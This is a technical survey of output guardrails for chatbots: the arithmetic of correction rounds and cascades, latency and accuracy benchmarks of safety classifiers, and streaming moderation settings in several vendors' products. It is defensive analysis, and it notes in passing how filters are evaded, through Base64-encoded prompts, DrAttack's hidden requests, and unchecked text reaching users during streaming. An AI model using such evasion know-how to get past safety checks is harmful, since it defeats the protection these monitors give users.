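Toxicity corrections probably do less damage, because a second response to a harmless question will usually be harmless and may be just as useful. But when only 8% of flags are right, even a low rate of damage can spoil more responses than the corrections repair. If one correction fixed 70% of the 90 toxic responses that the check caught, it would repair 63. Spoiling more than 6.3% of the 999 wrongly flagged responses would outweigh those repairs in number. An operator might accept that, since a toxic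 response can do more harm than a less useful one.

### How much toxic text remains

Corrections cannot remove toxic text that the check fails to flag, because the user receives that text straight away. In the example with 100 toxic responses in 100,000, a check with 90% recall lets 10 through. If the operator blocks everything the check flags, those 10 are the only toxic responses users receive.

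With corrections, users receive slightly more. Suppose that 30% of new attempts are toxic when they replace a toxic response. The first round then turns the 90 caught responses into 63 acceptable and 27 toxic ones. The check catches about 24 of the 27 and misses 2.7, so users receive 12.7 toxic responses in all. After three rounds the figure is 13.6. With p for the toxic share of first responses, r for recall and t for the chance that a replacement is toxic again, the toxic responses delivered, as a share of all requests, are

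p(1 − r) × (1 − (rt)ᴷ⁺¹) / (1 − rt)

This assumes that the operator blocks anything that fails the last check. It ignores acceptable responses that a needless correction replaces with toxic ones, but these would add only about 0.1 per 100,000 here. The total stays below 13.7 however many rounds the operator allows. The guardrail stops about 86% of toxic responses with corrections and 90% with blocking alone, but corrections give an acceptable answer to most of the 1,089 users who would otherwise have received an apology.

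How an application handles text that fails the last check matters more than the number of correction rounds. An application that allows one correction and then shows the text even if it fails would deliver the 24 toxic responses that the check caught, raising the total number of toxic responses delivered from 12.7 to 37. This can happen with Guardrails AI if the application ignores the validation marker.

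Iyengar gives a related formula for the chance that a system delivers a correct answer when it can make N attempts and its check is imperfect. If a is the chance that an attempt is correct and the check accepts it, and s is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, the chance of success is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ). More attempts make the check more likely to accept something, but they can't raise the chance of success above a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If a prompt produces toxic text 30% of the time and the check is the same as before, about 4% of the responses that the check accepts are toxic, whether it accepts the first attempt or the tenth.

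Across many prompts, outputs accepted on later attempts can be riskier than those accepted early. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains why this happens when a model writes code and tests decide which version to accept. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, and on the hard tasks that remain, a larger share of the code that passes the tests is faulty. Similarly, the prompts that reach a third round of toxicity checking are mostly ones that keep producing flagged text.

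Recall can also be much lower than 90%. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), the classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Checking the same text again may not help much if the checks share weaknesses. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

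### Cascades

The first check in a cascade uses an amount c₁ of time, money or computing power per response, and the second uses c₂. If the first check sends a share e of responses to the second, the cascade uses an average of c₁ + e × c₂ per response.

Suppose a classifier takes 0.05 seconds to check each response and sends 5% of responses to a judge that takes 0.6 seconds. The average check takes 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.08 seconds, 87% less than the 0.6 seconds it would take if the judge alone checked every response. With these timings, the cascade has the lower average unless the classifier escalates more than about 92% of responses. However, an escalated response goes through both stages, which takes 0.65 seconds. Because 5% of responses are escalated, the P99 checking time rises from 0.6 to 0.65 seconds.

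The formula can be misleading if the escalated responses are unusually long. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a system that sends easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to a model that costs 25 times as much. If 2% of questions go to the expensive model, the system appears to cost about 17 times less than using that model for everything. If those questions use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the saving shrinks to a factor of about 1.5.

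A cascade also changes accuracy, because it flags a response only if both stages flag it. Viola and Jones show that a cascade's recall is the product of its stages' recall rates, and that its false-alarm rate is the product of their false-alarm rates, provided that each stage's rates are measured on the cases that reach it. If the classifier catches 95% of toxic responses and the judge confirms 90% of those, overall recall is 85.5%. If the classifier escalates 5% of acceptable responses and the judge flags 10% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.5%. When 0.1% of responses are toxic, about 15% of this cascade's flags are correct, compared with 8% for the single check in the earlier example.

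Since the judge never examines what the classifier lets through, the classifier's threshold should be low enough to catch nearly everything toxic, even though this sends more responses to the judge. The first stage of Viola and Jones's face detector worked this way, passing close to 100% of faces while discarding about half of everything else. They also caution that later stages get harder cases than the first. A judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary text therefore probably understates its rate on the responses a classifier sends it.

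### Checks that run while the model is working

A check that runs alongside the model adds no delay if it finishes before the model does and has its own computing capacity. If it shares a processor with the model, it may slow generation.

An output check can run alongside the model if it examines the response in parts. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for a classifier that examines a response in sentence-sized chunks. Its average test response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check took 36 milliseconds. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, the model would generate that response in 3.2 seconds. Pausing for a check after every chunk would add 16 × 36 milliseconds, or about 0.58 seconds. If the model keeps generating text during the checks, only the last check adds delay, because each chunk takes 200 milliseconds to generate and the check on the previous chunk finishes well within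 that time. The total time is then the same as with a single 36-millisecond check at the end, but users can start reading earlier.

A check that examines every token has less time to spare. The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) scores one token while the model generates the next. It took 23.7 milliseconds per step when monitoring 64 responses at once on an otherwise idle H100 graphics processor. At that speed, it could keep up with a model that produces a token every 30 milliseconds, but with one that takes 20, it would fall behind by 3.7 milliseconds per token, or about 0.6 seconds over 160 tokens. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) uses the ratio between the check's time per token and the model's as its main measure of whether a check keeps up.

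A guardrail can add no delay if it runs while the model is still generating its response. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an unusual setting, using homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a language model on a user's prompt without being able to read the prompt or the response. Computing on encrypted data is very demanding, so generating a response of up to 200 tokens left plenty of time for a check. The researchers ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one H200 graphics processor and a guardrail on another. Each of the three guardrails they tested finished its check before the response was ready, so none added any delay.

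Llama Guard checked the prompt, while JBShield and GradSafe used signals from inside the model as it processed the prompt. None of the three examined the response. Min and colleagues left out checks on finished responses because these would have added directly to the user's wait.

The overlap also required about 140 GiB of additional memory when Llama Guard ran separately. Processing both models together could avoid this, but the system could then handle only 8 requests at a time instead of 16. JBShield needed only about 5 GiB, but attacks designed to extract harmful responses succeeded an average of 11.0% of the time with or without it. Llama Guard reduced that rate to 7.1% and wrongly rejected 1.8% of harmless prompts.

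## Benchmarks of classifier accuracy and speed

The calculations in the previous section depend on how long a check takes, what share of toxic responses it flags, and what share of acceptable responses it flags. Benchmarks measure these by running checks on labeled text. In papers from 2026, the time per text ranges from about 8 milliseconds for a small classifier to almost 10 seconds for a language model that writes out its reasoning.

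Many of these benchmarks contain only users' prompts, whereas an output guardrail checks responses. Most also define harm broadly, including requests for help with fraud or hacking as well as abuse and hate.

### How each kind of check reaches a verdict

The simplest checks search a text for fixed words or patterns, which takes very little time because they don't run a model. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, used patterns to find passages in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and decoded them before a classifier examined the prompt. This step took less than 0.1 milliseconds. In a test with 100 encoded harmful prompts, it raised the share that the classifier caught from 7% to 100%. However, patterns don't account for context, so a rule that flags the word "kill" would also flag a question about how to kill a computer process.

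A second approach uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a small classifier can learn which combinations are typical of harmful text. Reflex-Guard's embedding model has 33 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and represents each prompt as 384 numbers. On a T4, an older and relatively cheap graphics processor, the embedding took 35.3 milliseconds. The fastest of the seven small classifiers that Ahmed and colleagues tried took another 2.3 milliseconds.

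An encoder trained to classify text processes the whole text in one pass and outputs a label directly. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents one such classifier, LEG. One part labels the prompt as safe or unsafe, and another marks the words that make it unsafe. Both use the same encoder output, so the explanation requires little extra computation.

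Guards such as Llama Guard are language models that process the input in one pass and then write their verdict token by token, so a longer verdict takes more time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured an average of 3 tokens and 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, compared with 54 tokens and 244 milliseconds for Roblox Guard 1.0.

The slowest guards generate their reasoning before the verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful, and then a comparison of the two before generating a label and a list of the unsafe words.

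### Timings on an H100

Islam and Surdeanu compared LEG with other guards on an H100, an NVIDIA processor for data centres. They ran prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset through LEG one at a time and took some of the other guards' times from earlier papers.

| Guard | Type | Time per prompt | Who measured it |
|---|---|---:|---|
| LEG, three sizes | Encoder | 7.81, 8.28 and 14.57 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
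| Llama Prompt Guard 2, two sizes | Small classifier | 9.17 to 9.47 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| ToxicChat-T5-Large | Small language model | 31.95 ms | Islam and Surdeanu |
| GuardReasoner, three sizes | Language model that reasons first | 26 to 36 ms | GuardReasoner's developers |
| Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma | Language models that generate a label | Above 57 ms | DuoGuard's developers |

The table lists GuardReasoner, which writes a long explanation, as faster than Llama Guard 3, which writes about three tokens. Liu and colleagues timed the same three GuardReasoner models at 425 to 792 milliseconds, roughly 16 to 22 times the figures in the table. Islam and Surdeanu, however, regard the comparison as fair because every test used an H100.

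Batching probably explains much of this gap. A graphics processor can handle many texts at once, and a tester can divide the total time by the number of texts. The result measures throughput, but a user whose text is in the batch may have to wait for the whole batch to finish.

ARBITER's published times show that a batch average can greatly understate how long a single prompt takes. Islam and colleagues first reported 0.664 seconds per prompt on one H100, compared with 0.067 seconds for a version that doesn't reason. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) timed ARBITER again in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, which introduced a faster successor, LR-Guard. They reported 0.664 seconds per prompt in batches of 50, but 9.82 seconds when ARBITER handled one prompt at a time. The original figure was therefore almost certainly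 a batch average. At that rate, a batch of 50 takes about 33 seconds.

The tenfold difference between 0.664 and 0.067 seconds is still a useful guide to how much more computing ARBITER needs than a guard without reasoning. The 9.82-second figure is a better measure of the delay a single user would notice.

Liu and colleagues ran their tests in batches of 8 and did not name the processor. GuardReasoner's largest model generated about 285 tokens in 792 milliseconds, or one every 2.8 milliseconds. A model of that size usually generates text more slowly for a single request, so their times are probably batch averages too. If so, a batch of 8 took about 6.3 seconds. Their figures are more useful for comparing guards than for predicting how long a user would wait.

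Shorter reasoning reduces the delay. Islam and colleagues cite a study by NVIDIA researchers in which unrestricted reasoning increased a guard's latency by 170.7% compared with a version without reasoning. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence cut the increase to 34.9%. The NVIDIA team used eight A100 processors and software that groups requests as they arrive, so these percentages may not apply to a guard on a single processor.

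### Slow requests behind a fast average

Ahmed and colleagues timed Reflex-Guard's whole pipeline on 100 prompts, one at a time. With logistic regression, one of the simplest of the seven classifiers, the median time was 40.9 milliseconds, the mean was 53.2, and the 99th percentile was 325.8, eight times the median. An operator who planned around the mean might promise a check within 100 milliseconds, but the slowest requests would take more than three times that long.

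The test used only 100 requests, a tenth of the minimum that Gaikwad recommends, so the P99 depends on one or two slow ones and its exact value is uncertain. But the test shows that a check can sometimes take far longer than usual, even when there are no other users.

The embedding and the logistic regression together took 38.0 milliseconds on average, 15 less than the mean for the whole pipeline. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to data conversion, uneven scheduling on the graphics processor and the software's periodic memory clean-up. Adding up the time of each component would miss these delays. Their results also varied between measurements. Another classifier, LightGBM, averaged 54.9 milliseconds in one table and 65.2 in another, which moved it from second fastest to fourth.

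The 95.9% recall and 37.6-millisecond latency that the paper's summary reports for Reflex-Guard come from different versions of the system. The version with the HistGradientBoosting classifier achieved that recall, but its full pipeline had a median time of 53.3 milliseconds and a 99th-percentile time of 463.5 milliseconds. The 37.6 milliseconds is the sum of the component times for the LightGBM version.

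### Accuracy on prompts

Most of these papers report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A guard with 90% precision and 70% recall scores about 79%. The score falls sharply if either figure is low, but readers can't tell from the score alone which one it is.

The next table shows guards trained on WildGuardMix prompts and tested on three datasets. AEGIS2.0 mixes deliberate attacks with other prompts. ToxicChat consists of prompts real people sent to chatbots, and fewer than 7% are unsafe.

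| Guard | Parameters | F1 on WildGuardMix | F1 on AEGIS2.0 | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LEG, smallest | 22 million | 83.3 | 81.6 | 47.6 |
| LEG, largest | 304 million | 87.7 | 81.6 | 61.7 |
| ARBITER's baseline without reasoning | 8 billion | 88.0 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| ARBITER | 8 billion | 89.1 | 81.9 | 68.0 |
| LR-Guard | 8 billion | 88.9 | 82.3 | 69.3 |

On WildGuardMix, the largest version of LEG comes within 1.4 points of ARBITER and takes 15 milliseconds per prompt, compared with almost 10 seconds for ARBITER. The smallest LEG trails the other four guards by 4 to 6 points on that benchmark. On AEGIS2.0, all five guards score within a point of one another. The largest LEG falls clearly behind the 8-billion-parameter guards only on ToxicChat, where it scores 6 to 10 points lower.

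An operator may be able to close such a gap by training on more suitable data. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the largest LEG on ToxicChat's training prompts, its F1 on the ToxicChat test rose from 61.7 to 78.6. ARBITER's F1 rose to 82.3 with the same training data. Both gains are larger than any difference between the 8-billion-parameter guards in the table.

ARBITER did worse on ToxicChat than its baseline without reasoning. To test whether reasoning helps more generally, Islam and colleagues trained versions of their guard on each of the three datasets and tested each version on all three, making nine comparisons. With ordinary training, adding free-form reasoning lowered F1 in all nine, and adding the two-sided arguments lowered it in eight.

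ARBITER performs better because its developers changed the training method. Ordinary training counts every token equally, so a long explanation can outweigh the one-word verdict. Their method averages the errors separately for the reasoning, the verdict and the other parts of the output, and gives the verdict more weight. ARBITER beat the version without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, by an average of 1.5 points across all nine. But the researchers did not apply the new method to a guard without reasoning, so some or all of the gain may come from the training rather than the reasoning.

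The written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how the guard arrives at a label. Two people examined 200 of ARBITER's explanations and found that in about 15% of them, the final comparison did not match the label ARBITER then gave.

### Reasoning without writing it out

LR-Guard is designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without generating the reasoning text. Its developers add 32 special tokens to the end of each prompt: 8 for the case that the prompt is safe, 8 for the case that it is unsafe, and 16 for comparing the two. The model processes all 32 in one pass. The developers train the model so that its internal values at these tokens resemble those that ARBITER computes while writing the corresponding passages.

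On an H100 processing one prompt at a time, LR-Guard took 505 milliseconds, compared with 9.82 seconds for ARBITER. Most of LR-Guard's time went into formatting the final answer and listing the unsafe words, and a bare verdict took only 70 milliseconds. LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine comparisons, so removing the written reasoning did not reduce accuracy overall.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether the special tokens affect the verdict by replacing the internal values at those tokens with values from another prompt. When the other prompt had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. The tokens therefore carry information that the guard uses, but the experiment doesn't establish that this information is the same reasoning that ARBITER writes down.

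Liu and colleagues' RealGuard processes the text, then feeds its own internal state back in as the next input without converting it into words. It repeats this up to six times, stopping early if it estimates a probability above 70% that it has finished. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 1.6 repetitions, whereas GuardReasoner writes about 269 tokens of reasoning.

If a human reviewer wants an explanation of RealGuard's verdict, a separate small model can write one in about 245 milliseconds. A language model rated 88% of these explanations acceptable, but a fluent explanation can support a wrong verdict. In one example, a user asked "Is digoxen fatal?" and the chatbot said it was not, although an overdose of the heart drug digoxin can kill. RealGuard labelled the answer harmless, and the explanation described it as factual information.

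### Accuracy on responses

Liu and colleagues also tested guards on about 7,800 responses from five collections, using each collection's own labels to determine which were harmful. The table shows some of their results. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a loose labeling setting, and its figures here are for the strict one.

| Guard | How it decides | F1 | Recall | Time per text, in batches of 8 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
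| Llama Guard 3-8B | Generates a label | 65.1 | 53.6% | 29 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | Generates a label | 79.2 | 79.5% | 33 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | Generates a label | 81.1 | 82.4% | 54 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Generates a label | 81.3 | 83.0% | 64 ms |
| WildGuard | Generates a label | 77.9 | 72.3% | 74 ms |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Generates a label | 81.4 | 86.3% | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner-1B | Writes out its reasoning | 79.0 | 77.3% | 425 ms |
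| GuardReasoner-8B | Writes out its reasoning | 81.0 | 79.9% | 792 ms |
| CoLaGuard-8B | Reasons without text | 81.7 | 82.6% | 59 ms |
| RealGuard-8B | Reasons without text | 81.6 | 83.0% | 57 ms |

Roblox Guard had the highest recall but still missed about one harmful response in seven. Llama Guard 3 missed almost half, whereas it missed about a third of the harmful texts in *Safety-Flag*. The 90% recall in the previous section's examples is therefore optimistic for these collections, though a guard might do better on openly abusive text than on the wide range of harms they cover.

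Recall was usually higher on prompts than on responses. In the same study, WildGuard caught 90.5% of harmful prompts but 72.3% of harmful responses, and GuardReasoner-8B caught 89.6% of harmful prompts and 79.9% of harmful responses. Roblox Guard was an exception, with 83.6% on prompts and 86.3% on responses. The prompts and responses came from partly different collections, so the gap doesn't prove that responses are harder to judge. Even so, operators can't assume that a guard's recall on responses will match its recall on prompts.

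The best setting can also differ between prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard-8B scored higher on prompts with its loose setting (83.7 compared with 76.5) but higher on responses with its strict one (81.3 compared with 79.1). An operator who tuned the guard on prompts and kept that setting for responses would catch 74% of harmful responses instead of 83%.

Scores in Liu and colleagues' tests also depended heavily on the source of the responses. Llama Guard 3 scored 90.4 on responses from XSTest, a set of questions that tests for excessive caution, but only 44.9 on responses from SafeRLHF. RealGuard-8B's scores varied less, from 72.5 to 93.6. About 60% of the responses came from two datasets, BeaverTails and WildGuard. GuardReasoner and RealGuard were trained on the training portions of these datasets, which gives them an advantage over guards trained on other data.

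### Do size and reasoning earn their delay?

Among the three Qwen3Guard models, going from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters raised F1 on responses by 1.9 points and recall by about 3 percentage points, and added 21 milliseconds of delay. Going from 4 billion to 8 billion raised F1 by another 0.2 points and added 9 milliseconds. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, took twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and scored slightly lower on both prompts and responses.

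The first increase in model size may be worth the added delay. A 3-point rise in recall means the guard catches about 30 more of every 1,000 harmful responses, and few users would notice an extra 21 milliseconds. The evidence for using models larger than 4 billion parameters is weak in this family.

Having a classifier write out its reasoning is harder to justify. Liu and colleagues further trained three versions of each GuardReasoner model: one that gives labels directly, one that still writes out its reasoning, and one that reasons without text, as RealGuard does. These are the F1 scores on responses.

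| Size | Labels only | Written reasoning | Reasoning without text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 billion | 79.7 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| 3 billion | 80.0 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 79.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 |

The label-only version scored higher than written reasoning at the two smaller sizes and about 1 point lower at the largest. It took 29 to 68 milliseconds, compared with 425 to 792 for the original GuardReasoner models. However, all three versions started from models that had already learned to reason, which may have helped the label-only version, so a guard never trained on written reasoning might do worse.

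Guards that reasoned without writing text scored highest at 3 and 8 billion parameters and took about as long as guards that gave labels directly. They beat the label-only guards by just 1.3 to 1.4 points, and these comparisons used a single training run of each model. An operator might reasonably choose such a guard because it adds almost no delay, but its advantage in classifying responses is too small to outweigh a poor match with the operator's policy.

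A slow guard that reasons could still be useful as the second stage of a cascade, reviewing a small number of difficult cases. These benchmarks don't test that use, because they average over easy and difficult texts.

### False alarms on harmless text

XSTest includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" ARBITER and LR-Guard, both trained on WildGuardMix, flagged 4.8% and 4.0% of these questions, respectively. The same LR-Guard model flagged 5.3% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat, 6.1% in WildGuardMix and 40.1% in AEGIS2.0. After training on AEGIS2.0, LR-Guard still flagged 16.5% of the harmless prompts in that dataset. The datasets' labellers may have defined "unsafe" differently, in which case some of these apparent errors are disagreements about policy.

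The base-rate effect from the previous section appears in these tests too. On ToxicChat, LR-Guard caught 90.6% of unsafe prompts, but only 56.6% of its flags were correct.

Changing the threshold can improve a classifier's results without adding delay. After training on ToxicChat, the middle-sized LEG caught 89.5% of the unsafe prompts in that dataset, but only 54.1% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. When Islam and Surdeanu chose a new threshold using separate data, the model's F1 rose from 67 to 75. That gain is larger than the 3.7-point gap between the largest LEG and ARBITER on the same test.

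Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text, but it can be hard to tell how many more false alarms it causes. At its normal threshold of 0.25, Reflex-Guard missed all 60 prompts from DrAttack, an attack that hides harmful requests inside innocent-looking ones. At 0.03 it caught all of them. Ahmed and colleagues state that this caused no false alarms, because none of their 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. That conflicts with their report that the same classifier had 95.2% precision at 0.25, which means that more than 100 harmless prompts must have scored at least 0.25.

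The data in that study may also make Reflex-Guard look more accurate than it is. The harmful training prompts all came from one collection and the harmless ones from another, AlpacaEval, so the classifiers could learn to recognise the style of each collection. The harmful test prompts came from new sources, but the harmless ones came from AlpacaEval again. Reflex-Guard's false-alarm rate of about 5% could therefore be higher on a company's own traffic.

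### Judging the response instead of the prompt

A guard can also raise a false alarm when it correctly recognises a dangerous prompt but the model would have answered safely. Li and Zhan tested how much this matters with LoD, an existing guard for models that accept images as well as text. They ran the original version, which judges the input, then retrained its classifier with labels based on whether the model's response was harmful.

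With LLaVA 1.6, judging the output cut the share of safe cases that LoD blocked from 62.5% to 11.2%, but raised the share of harmful responses it missed from 0.3% to 9.5%. The original LoD had missed very few harmful responses because it blocked so much.

OutGuard, Li and Zhan's own guard, did better on both measures, blocking 7.5% of safe cases and missing 5.5% of harmful responses. It uses the internal values that the main model computes for the tokens of its response. Separate classifiers examine different layers, and the majority decides. Each decision took 0.21 seconds on average. An operator can use OutGuard only with access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell models as an online service usually don't provide.

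On unfamiliar data, OutGuard blocked 21% of safe cases with LLaVA and 26% with Qwen 3.5. With OutGuard, 58% and 63% of harmless XSTest questions ended in refusal, respectively, compared with 71% to 100% for the other guards. LR-Guard's figure on XSTest was much lower, at 4%, but the tests differ because Li and Zhan added a generated image to each question and appear to have counted any refusal, including those from the main model.

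Checking the response does not guarantee fewer false alarms. ProGuard, another guard in the same comparison, examines the finished output, but it blocked 65% of safe cases with LLaVA and missed 19% of harmful responses. Li and Zhan trained OutGuard and the modified LoD on their data but did not train ProGuard on it, which may account for some of the difference.

### What the benchmarks leave out

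These papers provide little evidence about languages other than English. Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG mainly on English and did not assess it in other languages. Reflex-Guard's test includes 800 harmful Bengali prompts, which Ahmed and colleagues produced by paraphrasing 315 originals, but the overall recall figure combines them with English prompts. The test has no harmless Bengali prompts, so a guard that flagged everything in Bengali would score perfectly on that part and be useless to people who write in Bengali. The same problem could affect English dialects that appear mostly in a dataset's toxic examples.

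Most of the timings exclude network delay. A company that runs LEG alongside its chatbot might add about 10 milliseconds to each response, but one that sends text to an outside moderation service must also wait for the data to travel. Ahmed and colleagues put that delay at 100 to 300 milliseconds, which would be longer than most guards that generate only a label take to run.

Queues can add even more delay. LR-Guard can process about two prompts a second with its full output when it handles them one at a time. If prompts arrive faster than that, the wait grows for as long as they do. In batches of 50, it can process about 16 a second, but each batch takes around 3 seconds, compared with half a second for a single prompt. An operator with heavy traffic must accept that wait, use smaller batches on more processors, or choose a faster guard.

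Benchmarks also contain a much higher share of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. In Reflex-Guard's test, 56% of the prompts were harmful, so a much larger share of its flags would probably be mistaken in live use.

Finally, scores depend on what each benchmark counts as harmful. A 2024 version of OpenAI's moderation service scored 61.4 on ToxicChat but 12.1 on WildGuardMix, which includes copyright violations and misinformation. The service has no category for either, so the low score is partly due to its different purpose. It could still be adequate for an operator who cares only about insults and hate.

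To measure a classifier's recall on its own chatbot's responses, an operator would have to label some of them according to its own rules. With 200 toxic examples, a measured recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If 1% of responses were toxic, a random sample would need about 20,000 responses to include 200 toxic ones.

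## Checking a response while it is being streamed

A full check needs the complete response, so an operator who waits for one loses the benefit of streaming. Checking the response in chunks and releasing each chunk after its check shortens the wait. The application can also show text immediately and run the check in the background, but the user may then read something toxic before the check flags it.

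The table extends the earlier example of a response that starts after 0.5 seconds and takes another 12 seconds to finish. The figures are for a model that produces 600 tokens at 50 per second and keeps generating during each 0.2-second check.

| Approach | First text appears | Last text appears | Most text shown before its check finishes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hold the whole response | 12.7 s | 12.7 s | None |
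| Hold 200-token chunks | 4.7 s | 12.7 s | None |
| Hold 50-token chunks | 1.7 s | 12.7 s | None |
| Show text, check every 200 tokens | 0.5 s | 12.5 s | About 210 tokens |

Smaller chunks let the user start reading sooner, but the 50-token version needs 12 checks instead of 3, and each check is based on less text. Chunking also shortens the wait only for responses longer than one chunk. *SentGuard*'s test responses average 160 tokens, so an operator using 200-token chunks would hold all of an average response.

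### NeMo Guardrails' defaults

In NeMo Guardrails, a developer has to turn on streaming for output checks. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the defaults: each chunk has 200 tokens, each check after the first also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk as context, and the user receives text before it is checked. The first check therefore covers tokens 1 to 200, and the second covers 151 to 400. If a check flags something, the stream ends with an error message.

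A developer can change one setting so that each chunk reaches the user only after it passes the check. At 50 tokens a second, holding back the first 200-token chunk delays the output by 4 seconds plus the time for the check. NVIDIA gives a "safety-first" example with 300-token chunks, which would take 6 seconds to fill at the same speed.

NVIDIA's documents give different descriptions of the default mode. According to the configuration page, the software collects a full chunk before passing it to the user, which would mean a 4-second wait even without a check. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says the software sends each token immediately and stores it for the check. The second description fits the timings in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, where the time to first token averaged 0.55 seconds with the default streaming settings and 3.68 seconds with streaming off. To fill a 200-token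 chunk in 0.55 seconds, the model would have had to generate more than 360 tokens a second.

The 3.1-second saving in that test comes from showing unchecked text. An operator who held each chunk until it passed would save less.

In the default mode, a user may receive up to 200 tokens, or about 150 words of English, before the check on them starts. NVIDIA leaves the application to handle toxic text that has already been sent. NVIDIA also says in the same article that checking in chunks keeps unsafe partial outputs from users, but this is true only when the software holds each chunk until it passes.

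The carried context helps checks catch toxic passages that cross a boundary between chunks. NVIDIA recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need more context and warns that checks on 128-token chunks can miss problems that span several chunks. This can happen even with the default settings. If a response introduces a mocking nickname for an ethnic group and uses it again 300 tokens later, the later check will not include the explanation of the nickname. When a check does catch a passage that crosses a boundary, the user has already received the first part of it.

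### Amazon Bedrock, Azure and OpenAI Guardrails

By default, Amazon Bedrock checks text before sending it to the user. In this synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds one or more chunks, applies the operator's policies and then releases the text. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately, checks them in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. Asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, because the user may already have the text when the check finds something to mask.

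For agents built on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default interval of 50 characters between guardrail checks. This is about 12 tokens, which the model in the earlier example would generate in a quarter of a second. A 2,400-character answer would need about 48 checks. Many sentences are longer than 50 characters, so a check could easily end in the middle of one. A longer interval reduces the number of checks but makes the text arrive in larger pieces.

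Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service offers a similar choice. *Content streaming* describes a default mode that holds and checks each chunk, and an Asynchronous Filter that sends text token by token without waiting. With the Asynchronous Filter, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, which is roughly 5 seconds of text at 50 tokens a second.

The Asynchronous Filter also reports how far the check has progressed and which characters each result covers, so an application can remove text that the filter flags late. However, the ranges are coarse. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the result that stops the stream covers almost 1,000 characters. Deleting the whole range could remove several acceptable sentences along with a toxic one.

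Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. Microsoft had planned to offer the faster option only to customers it had approved to modify their content filters, but it is now open to all customers.

OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* explains that OpenAI Guardrails completes every check before showing any output by default. If the developer turns on streaming, the input checks still run first, but the response goes straight to the user while the output checks run. The document describes no setting for holding back chunks. OpenAI warns that prohibited text may briefly appear during streaming, and recommends this mode only for low-risk applications where speed matters.

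Because these defaults differ, an operator who moved from Bedrock's default streaming mode to NeMo's would go from showing users only checked text to showing them text before it is checked.

### Why corrections and streaming fit badly

A retry or reprompt produces a new response, which may differ from the old one starting with the first word. If the user has already read part of the old response, the application has to replace that text or add the new response below it.

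When a streamed response has output guardrails, LangChain4j avoids this problem by storing all the partial text until the model has finished, running the guardrails, and replaying the text if it passes. The application still receives a stream, but the user waits as long as they would without streaming. In the 600-token example, the first text would appear after 12.7 seconds, or after about 25 seconds if the response needed one correction.

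Guardrails AI does not support reask on streamed responses, so a developer has to either log the failure or raise an exception. An exception lets the application stop the stream and show an apology, but the apology may appear below an unfinished sentence.

*HaloGuard 2.0* suggests another option, which is to keep the text already shown and replace the rest with a safe completion. This works best if the text shown is harmless, since the completion has to follow from it.

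An application can also withdraw toxic text after showing it, although a voice assistant cannot withdraw what it has already said. Withdrawing text protects users only if they have not yet read it. At 50 tokens a second, about 37 words appear each second, while most adults read about four. A threat at the end of a long passage might therefore disappear before the user reaches it, but a threat in the first sentence probably would not.

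### The Streaming Content Monitor

Developers train ordinary classifiers on complete responses, so these classifiers can be unreliable on unfinished ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) presents the Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier built for partial text. The monitor scores each token as the language model generates it, using the prompt and the response so far.

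The training set contained about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses, 12,837 of them with harmful responses. Some came from the WildGuard dataset and others from a model without the usual safeguards. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard voted on whether the newly generated responses were harmful. A language model then labelled each sentence, and a program marked every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful.

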